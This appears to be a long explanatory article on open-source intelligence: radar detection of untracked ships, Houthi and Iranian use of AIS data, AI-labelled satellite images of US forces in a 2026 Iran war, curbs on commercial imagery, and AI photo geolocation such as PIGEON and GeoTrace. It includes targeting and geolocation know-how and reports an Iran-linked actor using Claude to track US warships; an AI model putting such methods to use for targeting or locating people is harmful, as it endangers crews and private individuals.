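Suppose a 180-metre tanker broadcasts its position at 06:00 and 06:20, and the satellite passes at 06:08. At a steady 12 knots, the tanker should be about three kilometres along its route. A bright spot there in the image, with an estimated length of 170 metres, scores highly as a match for the tanker but poorly for a 30-metre trawler that was broadcasting nearby, because the trawler is much shorter. The program accepted the best available pairing, removed that ship and spot, and repeated. It counted the spots left over as ships that were "not publicly tracked".

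The number of ships that appear untracked depends on the score the program requires to match a ship in an image to a broadcast. If the threshold is too high, ships that were broadcasting look untracked, and if it is too low, untracked ships are given another ship's identity. Paolo and colleagues estimated that 17 million broadcasting ships should have appeared in the images and set the threshold to produce that many matches. This makes the total more reliable than any single match.

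They also had to decide which ships were fishing. At a resolution of about 20 metres, a fishing boat is only a pixel or two long, so they could tell very little from its appearance. A second neural network instead inferred whether a boat was fishing from its length and 11 maps of its surroundings, including water depth, distance from port and temperature. It was right about 90% of the time on test data.

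Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of the other ships. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the share of ships that are fishing boats. The study missed most vessels shorter than 15 metres and all vessels within a kilometre of the shore, so the true number of untracked boats is probably higher. False detections matter less, since Paolo and colleagues estimate them at 2% or lower.

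The neural network examined more than 62 million image tiles. A person spending one second on each would need over 17,000 hours, and would still have to match them with the 53 billion AIS positions. However, a coast guard interested in only one bay could do the same work for it by hand, using a few images and a ship-tracking website.

The study revealed fishing that AIS data misses. AIS data alone suggests that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of fishing, but the radar shows that 70% of detected fishing vessels are in Asia. From 2017 to 2019, the densest fishing in the world was west of the Korean Peninsula, where it peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters. The satellites also found an average of more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park.

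### When silence becomes a clue

Once a radar image shows the ship, its missing broadcast is also informative. Gaps in the submarine crew's Strava records were informative in the same way, but the reporters had to wait for the crew to start running again.

A missing AIS signal is a strong clue to smuggling only where most ships broadcast. Suppose 1,000 large ships use a strait and ten are smuggling, nine of them with AIS switched off. The table compares the case where only 20 of the honest ships are missing from the AIS data with the case where half are.

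| | Nearly all honest ships broadcast | Half of honest ships broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers with AIS off | 9 | 9 |
| Honest ships missing from AIS | 20 | 495 |
| Share of silent ships that are smuggling | 31% | 1.8% |

Ships can be missing from AIS records for many innocent reasons. Some are not required to carry AIS, satellites receive the signals poorly in some crowded waters, and some governments restrict the data from antennas on land. Paolo and colleagues note that most of the untracked cargo and energy ships were in parts of Asia with poor reception, so many may have been broadcasting. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), an earlier study that combined AIS with satellite radar, found no large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia.

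Researchers have since tried to distinguish ships that are hiding from ships that are simply absent from AIS records. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes a network that estimates a ship's type and tonnage from a radar image, because the duty to broadcast depends partly on size. The program looks for an AIS match only after it has judged whether the ship's transponder should be on. This rules out many small boats that don't have to broadcast, though the program could misclassify a ship whose estimated tonnage is near the legal limit. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) advises against calling an unmatched radar detection a dark vessel unless researchers document how they did the matching.

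Another new technique follows a ship with no AIS signal from one satellite image to the next. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) tested this on the satellite CogniSAT-6, which processed the images in orbit. The program looked for an alignment of two images that put ships of similar size in matching positions. In images taken off Dakar, it re-identified eight of ten ships whose AIS records confirmed the match, as well as one ship with no AIS signal. One such ship is little evidence, and the program considered only vessels at least 60 metres long. If the method works in general, though, it could track ships without AIS rather than only detect them in single images.

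Disabling AIS can also reveal which ships' operators feel threatened. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Red Sea Risk* (2026) counted 275 cases in the first half of 2024, up from 62 in the same months of 2023, in which ships disabled AIS over long distances in the Indian Ocean and Arabian Sea on voyages unrelated to the Red Sea. They included vessels linked to Israel, Britain and the United States, which were the ones the Houthis had threatened.

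### How the Houthis use AIS

The Houthis are an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, including part of its Red Sea coast. They began attacking merchant ships in late 2023 and by October 2025 had made more than 100 attacks, on vessels linked to over 60 countries, according to *New MARAD Advisory Urges Ships to Disable AIS Tracking in Red Sea* (Schuler, 2026; MARAD is the US Maritime Administration). The Houthis buy AIS ship-tracking data by subscription, according to CSIS. An adviser at US Central Command said at an Association of the U.S. Army event that a system designed to make shipping safer had "an inherent bug in it" (Defense One, 2024).

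AIS gives an attacker a ship's position, speed and course. Speed and course matter because a ship at 15 knots moves about 460 metres for each minute a missile is in flight. AIS also gives the ship's identity, which leads to public records of its owner and earlier voyages. The Houthis may target a ship because of who owns or charters it, or because it once called at an Israeli port, so their choice of target is a small example of the mosaic effect. Some crews tried to avoid being targeted by adding messages such as "All Crew Muslim" to their AIS profiles. Security sources told GDN Online that this was unlikely to help, because Houthi intelligence was much more thorough.

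Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Houthis needed machine learning. The Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, is 18 miles wide at its narrowest, and about 28 ships a day passed through it in early November 2026. One person with a subscription could look them all up in a morning. Cheap data made the difference, and software would save little work with so few ships to check.

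AI may matter more for following warships, which often don't broadcast their positions. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, reported that this user had tracked US naval forces with the model and researched weaknesses in shipboard systems. This shows that someone thought the model useful for targeting, but not that any attack succeeded because of it.

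### Why captains cannot simply go dark

Turning off AIS seems to help ships avoid being hit. The EU's naval mission in the Red Sea said in 2024 that only 6% of Houthi missile attacks over eight months had hit their target when the ship's AIS was off, the shipping newspaper TradeWinds reported. Captains who turned AIS off probably also took other precautions, such as changing speed or sailing further from the coast, which may explain part of the low hit rate. In March 2026 MARAD advised American ships to consider turning AIS off in the area, provided this did not endanger navigation, but noted that the Houthis had hit ships both with AIS on and with it off.

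A ship that stops broadcasting on AIS, which exists to prevent collisions, also becomes harder for other ships to avoid. The waters where a captain most wants to hide are often narrow and busy, which makes a collision more likely.

Merchant ships take the shortest route at a steady speed, so attackers can also predict where a dark ship will be from its earlier tracking data, as CSIS points out. If a ship goes dark 100 nautical miles from the Bab el-Mandeb while making 14 knots, it should arrive in about seven hours. Even if its speed varies by a knot either way, the arrival window is only roughly an hour. MARAD therefore also told ships to vary their routes and speeds and not to repeat voyage patterns.

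Ships can also be found without AIS. Ordinary merchant radar shows a ship's position, course and speed, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which describes how an Iranian vessel in the region could have combined radar with reports from small boats. In October 2026, the US military said that Iran was hiding scouts among the boats near the Strait of Hormuz to find targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Destroy a Dhow Suspected of Conducting Surveillance for Iran* (2026). Wi-Fi networks, cargo sensors and weather-reporting tools also give off signals. Le Monde found the French carrier through a sailor's run, using data from a watch rather than the ship's own equipment.

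The Houthis may now have better sources than AIS. On 20 July 2026 they declared an embargo on Saudi shipping in the Red Sea. After attacks on two Saudi-linked tankers that week, The Maritime Executive's *Houthis May be Using Real-Time Satellite Intelligence for Targeting* raised the possibility that they were receiving current satellite information. If so, a ship not broadcasting AIS would be much easier to find. In August an attack in the Bab el-Mandeb killed four crew members on a small cargo ship, according to Yemen's transport ministry. The Houthis had not claimed the attack when MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) appeared. The ship was at anchor, so a single sighting there would have been enough to locate it.

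An earlier MARAD advisory, quoted in American Maritime Officers' *MARAD Issues New Maritime Advisory for Red Sea Travel*, strongly advised ships to switch AIS off in the Red Sea but recommended using it in the Persian Gulf. One reason, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, was that Iranian forces had seized ships in the Gulf and justified some of the seizures by saying the ships weren't transmitting. People claiming to be Yemeni officials have also told ships in the Red Sea to turn AIS back on, and MARAD advises ships to ignore them.

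The conflict was still unresolved in November 2026, when Iranian attacks and an American naval blockade of Iran overlapped. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant crews, said Iran's Revolutionary Guard was putting pressure on ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, particularly those with AIS on. Independent trackers counted between a few and a dozen or so transits a day while the US Navy was assisting about 30, so many ships evidently had AIS off. But JMIC said ships in the Gulf of Oman, just outside the strait, were expected to keep AIS on unless security threats prevented it. American forces there had already turned back 147 ships and disabled five. A captain who turns AIS off to get past the Revolutionary Guard has to choose when to turn it back on, and if the captain waits too long, the US Navy may think the ship is running the blockade.

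## AI-labelled satellite images of US forces in the 2026 Iran war

In February 2026 a Chinese company called MizarVision began using social media to publish free satellite images of the American forces gathering around Iran. The images had labels, produced with the help of AI, that identified aircraft, air-defence batteries and ships. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and drones. Some of them struck bases that MizarVision had just shown.

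In April a US intelligence source said that Iran was using the images to find targets, and in May the State Department sanctioned the company. The images may well have helped Iran, but it is hard to say how much, because Iran also had its own satellite and reportedly had help from Russia and from other Chinese companies.

### What MizarVision posted

MizarVision started in Hangzhou in 2021 and has fewer than 200 employees, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. Zwartz and Calderwood (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, for Australia's ABC News, that the Chinese government owns 5.5% of the company. MizarVision had followed two American aircraft carriers since at least 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story in To Vima. FlightGlobal reported that it first posted on X on 24 February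 2026, during the American build-up.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | MizarVision reportedly publishes its first large batch of images |
| 24 February | It shows where Patriot air-defence systems stand at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia |
| 26 February | It shows aircraft on the deck of the carrier Gerald R. Ford, and the carrier Abraham Lincoln near a supply ship off Oman |
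| 27 February | It shows 11 F-22 fighters at Ovda in Israel and dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan |
| 28 February | The war begins, and MizarVision shows the Patriot batteries around al-Udeid in Qatar |
| 27 March | An Iranian attack reportedly damages an E-3 radar plane at Prince Sultan |
| 5 April | ABC News reports the US intelligence assessment |
| 8 May | The State Department announces sanctions |

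Zwartz and Calderwood counted at least six posts about Prince Sultan Air Base in the week before the war. Less than 48 hours after the last of them, Iran attacked the base and fatally wounded an American service member.

The company also posted pictures of Iranian forces, including a ship that carries drones, but did not state that ship's location.

Observers disagree about why the company gives its work away. Michael Dahm, who studies China's aerospace forces, told ABC that this is a bad business model and that, if it continued, he would suspect someone was paying for it, possibly the Chinese government or military. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a different explanation from Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official. The American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had surprised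 Beijing, and Wilder thought Chinese intelligence wanted to show how much it could see. The posts may also have been advertising, since the company sells analysis and the war brought it a large audience.

### What the software did

The software finds objects in a satellite image, labels them by type and counts them. The task suits the kind of classifier that the Missouri team trained on missile sites, except that the classifier must tell many types of aircraft and equipment apart. The Wall Street Journal could not verify the company's claims about its analysis.

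MizarVision then combined the images with other public records. On 28 February it used flight-tracking data to follow a US Navy patrol plane from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the Lincoln was operating, and concluded that the plane was probably protecting the carrier. This is an example of the mosaic effect, because an aircraft that broadcasts its position can reveal the location of a carrier that broadcasts nothing. Six hours after the last sighting, a carrier sailing at 20 knots could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of some 150,000 square kilometres. An analyst can use a patrol plane's track to decide where in that area to look first.

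Software saves much less work at an air base, because the base's location is already known. Suppose an analyst wants to list the aircraft at 15 bases every day. An F-22 is about 19 metres long, or 38 pixels in an image with half-metre pixels, so a trained person can recognise one. At half an hour per base and $30 an hour, identifying the aircraft by eye costs $225 a day. Correcting a program's labels for five minutes per base costs about $38. But if one image of each base costs $300, the images cost $4,500 a day, and the software reduces the total by only about 4%.

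Readers of MizarVision's posts paid for neither the images nor the analysis. They saved mostly because MizarVision chose to publish, and much less because of the automation. By the rough test used for the earlier cases, the labels were a convenience, because a patient person with the same images could have counted the same aircraft.

Automation matters more to a company that watches many places at once. MizarVision posted about the Gulf, the US base at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, an Australian frigate near Taiwan and a new plant belonging to the chipmaker TSMC. Jing'an Technology, a rival in Hangzhou, said it had followed more than 100 American warships by cross-checking ship and flight data within days, and had recorded over 100,000 military-related movements. A person spending 30 seconds on each movement would need more than 800 hours to review them.

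Jing'an also released what it said was a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers, and later deleted it. American officials told the Post they doubted that such firms could intercept stealth bombers' communications. They were more worried about the intent than the present capability.

Both companies had reason to exaggerate. MizarVision says on its website that it tracked the American build-up months before the Maduro operation. If the operation still surprised Beijing, then Beijing could not tell from the images when or how the Americans would act. The F-22s at Ovda were likewise a strong sign that something was coming, but they did not reveal the date.

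### Where the images came from

MizarVision owns no satellites and does not say where it gets its images. China's foreign ministry said only that they came from open sources and that this was a routine market practice.

One possible supplier is Chang Guang, which runs Jilin-1, China's largest fleet of imaging satellites, with more than 150 in orbit. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, understood that MizarVision was buying a lot of images from such operators. But some specialists doubt that Jilin-1 can produce images as good as the published ones. A group of Chinese scholars and former officers that monitors the South China Sea argued on X that most of the originals were American or European. They based this on ephemeris data, which give each satellite's position over time, so anyone who knows when a picture was taken can check which satellites were overhead.

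The Western companies denied involvement. Vantor, formerly Maxar, said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet said MizarVision was not a client and that it had confirmed the firm's wartime images did not come from Planet satellites. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Pentagon about reports that MizarVision might have used Airbus data. Airbus replied that his letter contained many inaccuracies.

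These statements could all be true if MizarVision bought Western images through resellers or copied them from public websites, and used Chinese satellites for the rest. A person in China's private defence industry told the Post that the firm analysed publicly available Western images but had no real-time access to American ones.

The question matters because limits on what American companies sell can keep only American images out of Iranian hands. On 13 March, after Planet and Vantor had restricted their images of the region, MizarVision announced that Chinese satellites had photographed F-22s at an Israeli base for the first time. If that was true, MizarVision had still obtained the kind of picture the American limits were meant to keep out of enemy hands.

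### Did the posts help Iran choose targets?

The main accusation comes from an anonymous source in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, who told ABC that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was monitoring the material and using it to rank targets for missiles and drones. The source also said Iran had later targeted specific equipment that the company had identified. A second US government source confirmed that the classified assessment existed. The evidence behind it remains secret, and FlightGlobal and the Wall Street Journal each wrote that it was unclear whether Iran had used Chinese images in its attacks.

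The fact that the posts came before the strikes is weak evidence that Iran used them, because MizarVision had labelled so much. Suppose a base has 50 objects worth attacking and the company has labelled 45 of them. If Iran had never seen the posts and hit ten of the 50 at random, about nine would still have been labelled. Al-Udeid is also the largest American base in the Middle East, so Iran hardly needed the posts to identify it as a target.

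An Iranian strike on an outdated position would be better evidence. If a crew moved a battery after MizarVision had labelled it, and an Iranian missile then hit the empty spot, the attackers had probably relied on an old image, perhaps MizarVision's. The DIA source gave ABC no such example.

Most of the known damage was also to fixed targets. The Post compared satellite images and found 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites, so structures made up 95% of the total (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An attacker can find a building in an image that is years old, though some of the structures held radars that may have been newer. The 95% share is probably too high, because crews can tow a damaged aircraft away before the next satellite passes, while a ruined hangar stays in place.

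Recent images matter most for aircraft and mobile batteries. The strike on the E-3 at Prince Sultan is the best candidate for one that such an image made possible, because an E-3 is valuable, scarce and hard to hide. But the attack came on 27 March, a month after the posts of late February. Iran could have learned from those posts that the base hosted E-3s, but not where one would be parked that day. MizarVision posted more maps of American aircraft in Saudi Arabia during March, so a newer one could have helped. According to The Space Review, Iranian strikes also reportedly damaged several refuelling aircraft.

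Zwartz (2026), in *Chinese AI Helping Iran Target US Forces with 'Incredible Precision'*, asked two analysts about the assessment, which neither had seen. Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian general with a financial interest in DroneShield, an Australian defence company, said that anything left in one spot for 24 hours could now be vulnerable, and that Iran might be able to target something as small as 0.3 square metres. The first remark is more useful, because the second seems to confuse targeting accuracy with the pixel size of sharp commercial images, which is about 0.3 metres. Pixel size affects how much detail an image shows, but not how accurately a drone flies.

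The other analyst, Fedasiuk, said that Iran had no robust access to satellites and that MizarVision gave it that capability. Nine days later the Financial Times reported that the Revolutionary Guard had acquired a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, in 2024 and had used it to watch American bases before and after strikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases in Middle East* (2026). That weakens Fedasiuk's argument, though a satellite passes over a base only at certain times, and posts from MizarVision, which has several suppliers, could still have filled the gaps.

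The Post reported that Russia was also giving Iran targeting information, and in September SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) described Russian help with satellite images. When reporters asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether adversaries were sharing intelligence with Tehran, he said that they were doing some things they shouldn't and that "ultimately we move things around".

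The State Department's sanctions notice, *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), accuses three Chinese companies. According to the notice, The Earth Eye provided satellite images to Iran, Chang Guang photographed American and allied facilities to support Iranian requests, and MizarVision "published open-source images" of American military activity. The notice refers generally to images that enable Iran's strikes, but the only conduct it describes by MizarVision is publication. Chang Guang has denied earlier American accusations that it helped the Houthis and Russian fighters in Ukraine.

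| Possible source | Could anyone get it? | Evidence that Iran used it |
|---|---|---|
| MizarVision's posts | Yes | Two anonymous US sources, describing a secret assessment |
| American companies' images | Yes, by paying, until the limits began | None in public as of May |
| Images from Chang Guang and The Earth Eye | Not those supplied to Iran directly | The State Department's accusations |
| Iran's satellite, TEE-01B | No | Financial Times investigation |
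| Russian intelligence | No | Washington Post reporting and Hegseth's partial confirmation |

Only the first two rows count as public data here, and the evidence for them is the weakest. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the pattern of Iran's attacks suggests it had outside images and analysis. By March, Iran was firing fewer missiles but aiming more of them at radars, refuelling aircraft and command posts. The inference is reasonable, but any of the five sources could have produced that pattern, as could a shrinking missile stock that forced Iran to choose targets more carefully.

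Before the war began, anyone with a social media account could learn from public data how many F-22s were in Israel and where the Patriots stood in Saudi Arabia. That was a loss of secrecy, whoever used the information. No published evidence connects a particular strike to a particular post. Even if Iran did use the posts, it might have learned the same things from its own satellite and its suppliers a little later or at higher cost.

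When the US struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, the Pentagon sent a group of B-2 bombers west over the Pacific to mislead people who watch flight-tracking websites, while the real strike force flew east. A base full of refuelling aircraft is harder to disguise. Moving aircraft more often makes old images less useful, but it takes crews and fuel away from other work.

### The American companies restrict their images

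Planet was the first company to announce limits. It operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, more often than any other commercial company, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). On 6 March it put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within days it extended the hold to two weeks and added all of Iran, as Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reported.

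On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region dating back to 9 March, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. The company expected the policy to last until the war ended, but would release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet's stated reason throughout was that adversaries might use its images against American and allied forces and civilians. In March the company said it had consulted experts inside and outside the government but was not acting on a government request, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* (EO is short for Earth observation). But in April it said the government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily.

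Vantor told Reuters that nobody in the government had contacted it. It said it had for years reserved the right to tighten access to its images during conflicts, and was now doing so in parts of the Middle East. Its controls can limit who orders new images or buys existing ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or adversaries are attacking. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported on 10 March that both major American companies were delaying or blocking images of the region.

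A satellite image company may act on the US government's wishes without a formal request. In the New York Times opinion video *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger points out that the government is these companies' biggest customer, so they have reason to heed any pressure from it. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025.

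Since 1992, American satellite companies have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the licences allow the government to order them to withhold images for national security. People in the industry call this power shutter control, and the government has never formally used it, including in 2026. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Since 2020, the rules have required any restriction to cover the smallest area and the shortest time necessary. Those conditions apparently don't apply to voluntary requests, and the 2026 limits covered several countries for months.

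Satellite companies had limited images before 2026. Planet and Maxar delayed or restricted pictures of Gaza in 2023, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab said the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew about it, but Columbia Journalism Review called the scope and duration of the new limits unprecedented.

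### The school in Minab

On 28 February a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) recounts how reporters at the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC, Bellingcat and elsewhere used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as an American Tomahawk. Planet's sharper images let the BBC study several strikes on the school and the military base beside it. Many news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion, although Hegseth told Congress that the inquiry was still open.

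The investigators did this work in the few days before Planet's first hold. Under the later rules, they would have had to wait two weeks or ask the company for an exception. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said that independent evidence matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing over what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said that his team can still reach findings without recent images, but has to qualify them more until it can confirm them visually.

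Reporters found ways around the limits. Some bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Bellingcat used free radar data from the European Sentinel-1 satellites to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. For New Lines Magazine, Chris Osieck and his colleagues traced strikes on oil depots in Tehran by using weather satellite data to model smoke and wind, then matching the results with social media videos.

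The gap made it more laborious for the Post to count damaged American sites. Iran had published satellite images of more than 100 successful strikes. The reporters could not trust these on their own, so they compared them with older high-resolution images from Planet and newer, coarser ones from the European satellites, and the Iranian images appeared genuine. They also searched the older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images had not shown. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that with recent Planet images they could have analysed the damage more precisely and with full confidence.

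Readers thus learned about damage to American bases partly because Iran chose to show it. Bill Greer, whose nonprofit Common Space wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups, worries about this kind of selective release. He says people trust satellite images, so a government can mislead them by releasing only some, even if every image is real.

Aid groups and human rights investigators lost more than news organizations did, because their work can take months and often concerns places they cannot visit. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), the limits make it harder to investigate possible war crimes and to judge what people in the affected areas need. The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, which are far from most American bases. Airwars, a London group that investigates harm to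 civilians, had used Planet's images to document the effects of American strikes in Yemen and to help identify the Israeli vehicles probably responsible for killing the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah in 2023. Its director, Emily Tripp, argued that if only stories with expensive satellite pictures are believed, groups without them will struggle to make anyone in power listen.

### Would a shorter delay have been enough?

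Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that adversaries should not be able to use commercial images for targeting. But he thought a two-week delay solved that problem and doubted the indefinite hold added anything. He guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. Greer also suspected that the limits were about more than protecting troops.

The dates support Lair's point about the delay. By 4 April, Planet's 14-day rule would have released every image taken up to 21 March, so the new policy withheld pictures that were as much as 26 days old. Pictures that old are of little use to an attacker looking for a parked aircraft, but very useful to a journalist measuring damage to a building.

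The government's requests to hold back images have some justification. Old images still show where fuel tanks, radars and barracks stand, but fresh ones show an attacker which of them a first strike missed. Planet spoke of an extended window of risk for recent images. A long delay keeps an attacker from checking its results, which could save lives at a base that Iran is attacking repeatedly. But this argument justifies a long hold on images of American bases much better than one on images of Gaza or all of Iran. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys commercial images for the government, declined to explain their requests.

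There is also no proof that officials made the request to avoid embarrassment. They had a motive, because the images had shown a mistaken strike on a school and more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. But a government worried about its soldiers would have made much the same request, at least at first.

### Foreign suppliers

Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Greer says the Iranians still get their data while the public loses access. China has more than 640 commercial Earth-observation satellites and launched over 120 of them in 2025, according to Chinese state media. Xrtech, a Dubai company that says it works with a Chinese state-owned operator, advertises "no export license delays".

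This objection is strong for Iran, which had its own satellite and willing suppliers, but weaker for smaller enemies. The Houthis rely partly on bought data, and an armed group without a patron would find it harder to replace a company that photographs nearly everything every day. American limits may also have raised the price of images or slowed their delivery for everyone, although nobody has published figures. If some of MizarVision's earlier pictures came from Western companies, stricter controls on resellers could have stopped it from getting them.

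The 2020 rules already took into account that foreign satellites can collect much of the same data. The limits could also hurt American companies over time. After Washington suspended Ukraine's access to its unclassified image service in 2025, companies such as Vantor saw more governments become interested in having their own satellites and data.

### The position in late 2026

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had begun to restore its images that summer. By November Planet had only partly restored them, and Ballinger said that researchers had faced a blackout for much of the year.

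On 20 July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that would enforce restrictions on satellite companies under government contract, to stop them from publishing sensitive images that could harm national security. Payload concluded that this would effectively end the companies' ability to regulate themselves. The bill would apply only to contractors, but those probably include the companies journalists depend on most, because the government is those companies' largest customer.

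ICEYE, which sells radar images, did not oppose the bill, but asked the director of national intelligence to involve companies in designing the oversight. The bill would also push agencies to use more commercial images, so these companies could gain government business while losing some public customers.

The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, according to Militarnyi. Ballinger and Toombs fear that the plan will give officials more control over what the public can see. It could instead set a fixed delay and a defined area, making it narrower than April's open-ended request. Neither version would bind Chang Guang, which has no American contract to lose and has been under American sanctions since 2023.

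## Working out where a photograph was taken

American satellite companies could hold back images of the Gulf because only a few companies take them. Ordinary photographs come from billions of phones, and people post them without a licence or delay. A phone can save its coordinates in the picture file, which is how Iraqi insurgents found the American helicopters in 2007. Deleting the coordinates still leaves the signs, trees and buildings in the background. Geolocating a photograph means using such details to work out where the photographer stood.

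Until recently, working out where a photograph was taken required a skilled person. Software now does it, using either a model trained only to locate photographs or a general language model that can read images.

### Choosing a cell on the map

The best-known specialised program came from Stanford. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) describe in *PIGEON* how they trained it for GeoGuessr, an online game whose players see a place in Google Street View and mark on a map where they think it is.

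Neural networks are bad at predicting latitude and longitude directly. The Stanford team therefore used an approach that Google had introduced in 2016. They divided the world into cells, and the network estimated how likely each cell was to contain the place in the picture. To make the cells, they merged neighbouring administrative districts until each cell held enough training pictures, and split the most crowded districts. They never merged across a national border, because road markings and signs often change there.

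They trained the network on 100,000 places from the game, with four pictures of each that together covered the full circle. If only one cell had counted as right, a guess in the next cell would have been as wrong as a guess on another continent. They therefore gave partial credit to nearby cells, using distances in kilometres from the photographed place:

*credit = exp(−(distance to this cell's centre − distance to the right cell's centre) / 75)*

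If a place lies 10 km from the centre of its own cell and 60 km from the centre of a neighbouring cell, its own cell gets a credit of 1 and the neighbouring cell gets exp(−50/75) = 0.51. A cell 1,000 km away gets almost none.

PIGEON then refined the guess. In each of the five most likely cells, it found the group of training pictures most similar to the new one. It chose among these groups using each group's similarity and its cell's probability, then answered with the training location in the chosen group that looked most like the new picture. This step raised the share of guesses within a kilometre of the right spot from 1.3% to 4.8%. But PIGEON could only answer with one of its 100,000 training locations. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, these would be nearly 40 km apart, which probably helps explain why its guesses were rarely within a kilometre.

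### How to score a guess

PIGEON's median error was 44 km on 5,000 places it had not seen before, so half of its guesses were closer than that. Of its guesses, 5.4% were within 1 km (roughly the right street), 40.4% within 25 km (the right city) and 78.3% within 200 km (the right region).

A program's median error can hide the results that matter most for privacy. Suppose two programs each place 100 photographs. The first is off by 20 km every time. The second is off by 300 metres on 30 photographs and by 800 km on the other 70. The median error is 20 km for the first program and 800 km for the second, but only the second ever finds the right neighbourhood. Its median would be the same if it had been off by 800 km on all 100 photographs.

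GeoGuessr's points have a similar weakness. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as 5,000 × exp(−distance / 1,492), with distance in kilometres. A guess 1 km off earns 4,997 points and one 25 km off earns 4,917, so a player can score very well without finding the right street.

In 458 matches of GeoGuessr, PIGEON beat players in the top division, the best 0.01%. It then won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals.

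Ordinary photographs were harder, partly because they show only one direction. An early version of PIGEON had a median error of 131 km with one picture and 61 km with four. The team also trained a version for single photographs on more than four million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. It placed 11.3% of the pictures in a standard collection of general photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, but only 0.7% of those in a Street View collection. The main reason may be that between 58% and 77% of the places in the general collections also appeared in its training pictures, compared with 8% of those in the Street View collection.

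Haas and colleagues believed theirs was the first leading paper in five years without military funding. The Department of Defense and the US Army had supported other recent work. They published their code but withheld the trained network because of the risk of misuse.

### Reasoning from visible clues

A general language model needs no special training to work out where a photograph was taken. The user supplies the picture and asks. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can crop and enlarge an image and search the web while they work on an answer (OpenAI, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison watched o3 crop one photograph 25 times and found this a little performative.

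Good human GeoGuessr players identify the broad area first, then narrow it down. Casapu, a world champion, told Georgia Tech that he starts with things that stay the same throughout a country, such as roads and electricity poles, then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GeoTrace that uses a similar order. The model first lists the visible clues without guessing the location. It then settles on a country, state, city and street in turn, searching the web as it goes, and checks that the levels agree. Of 525 photographs, GPT-5-mini placed 7.6% within a kilometre of the true location when simply asked where each was taken, 11.1% with web search, and 17.0% with the full method.

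In one example, a photograph of a shopping street showed the names of three chains. Each name alone is a weak clue, but the model found a district in Austin, Texas, that had all three. It also suggested which apartment building the photographer was in. The mosaic effect can therefore occur within a single picture.

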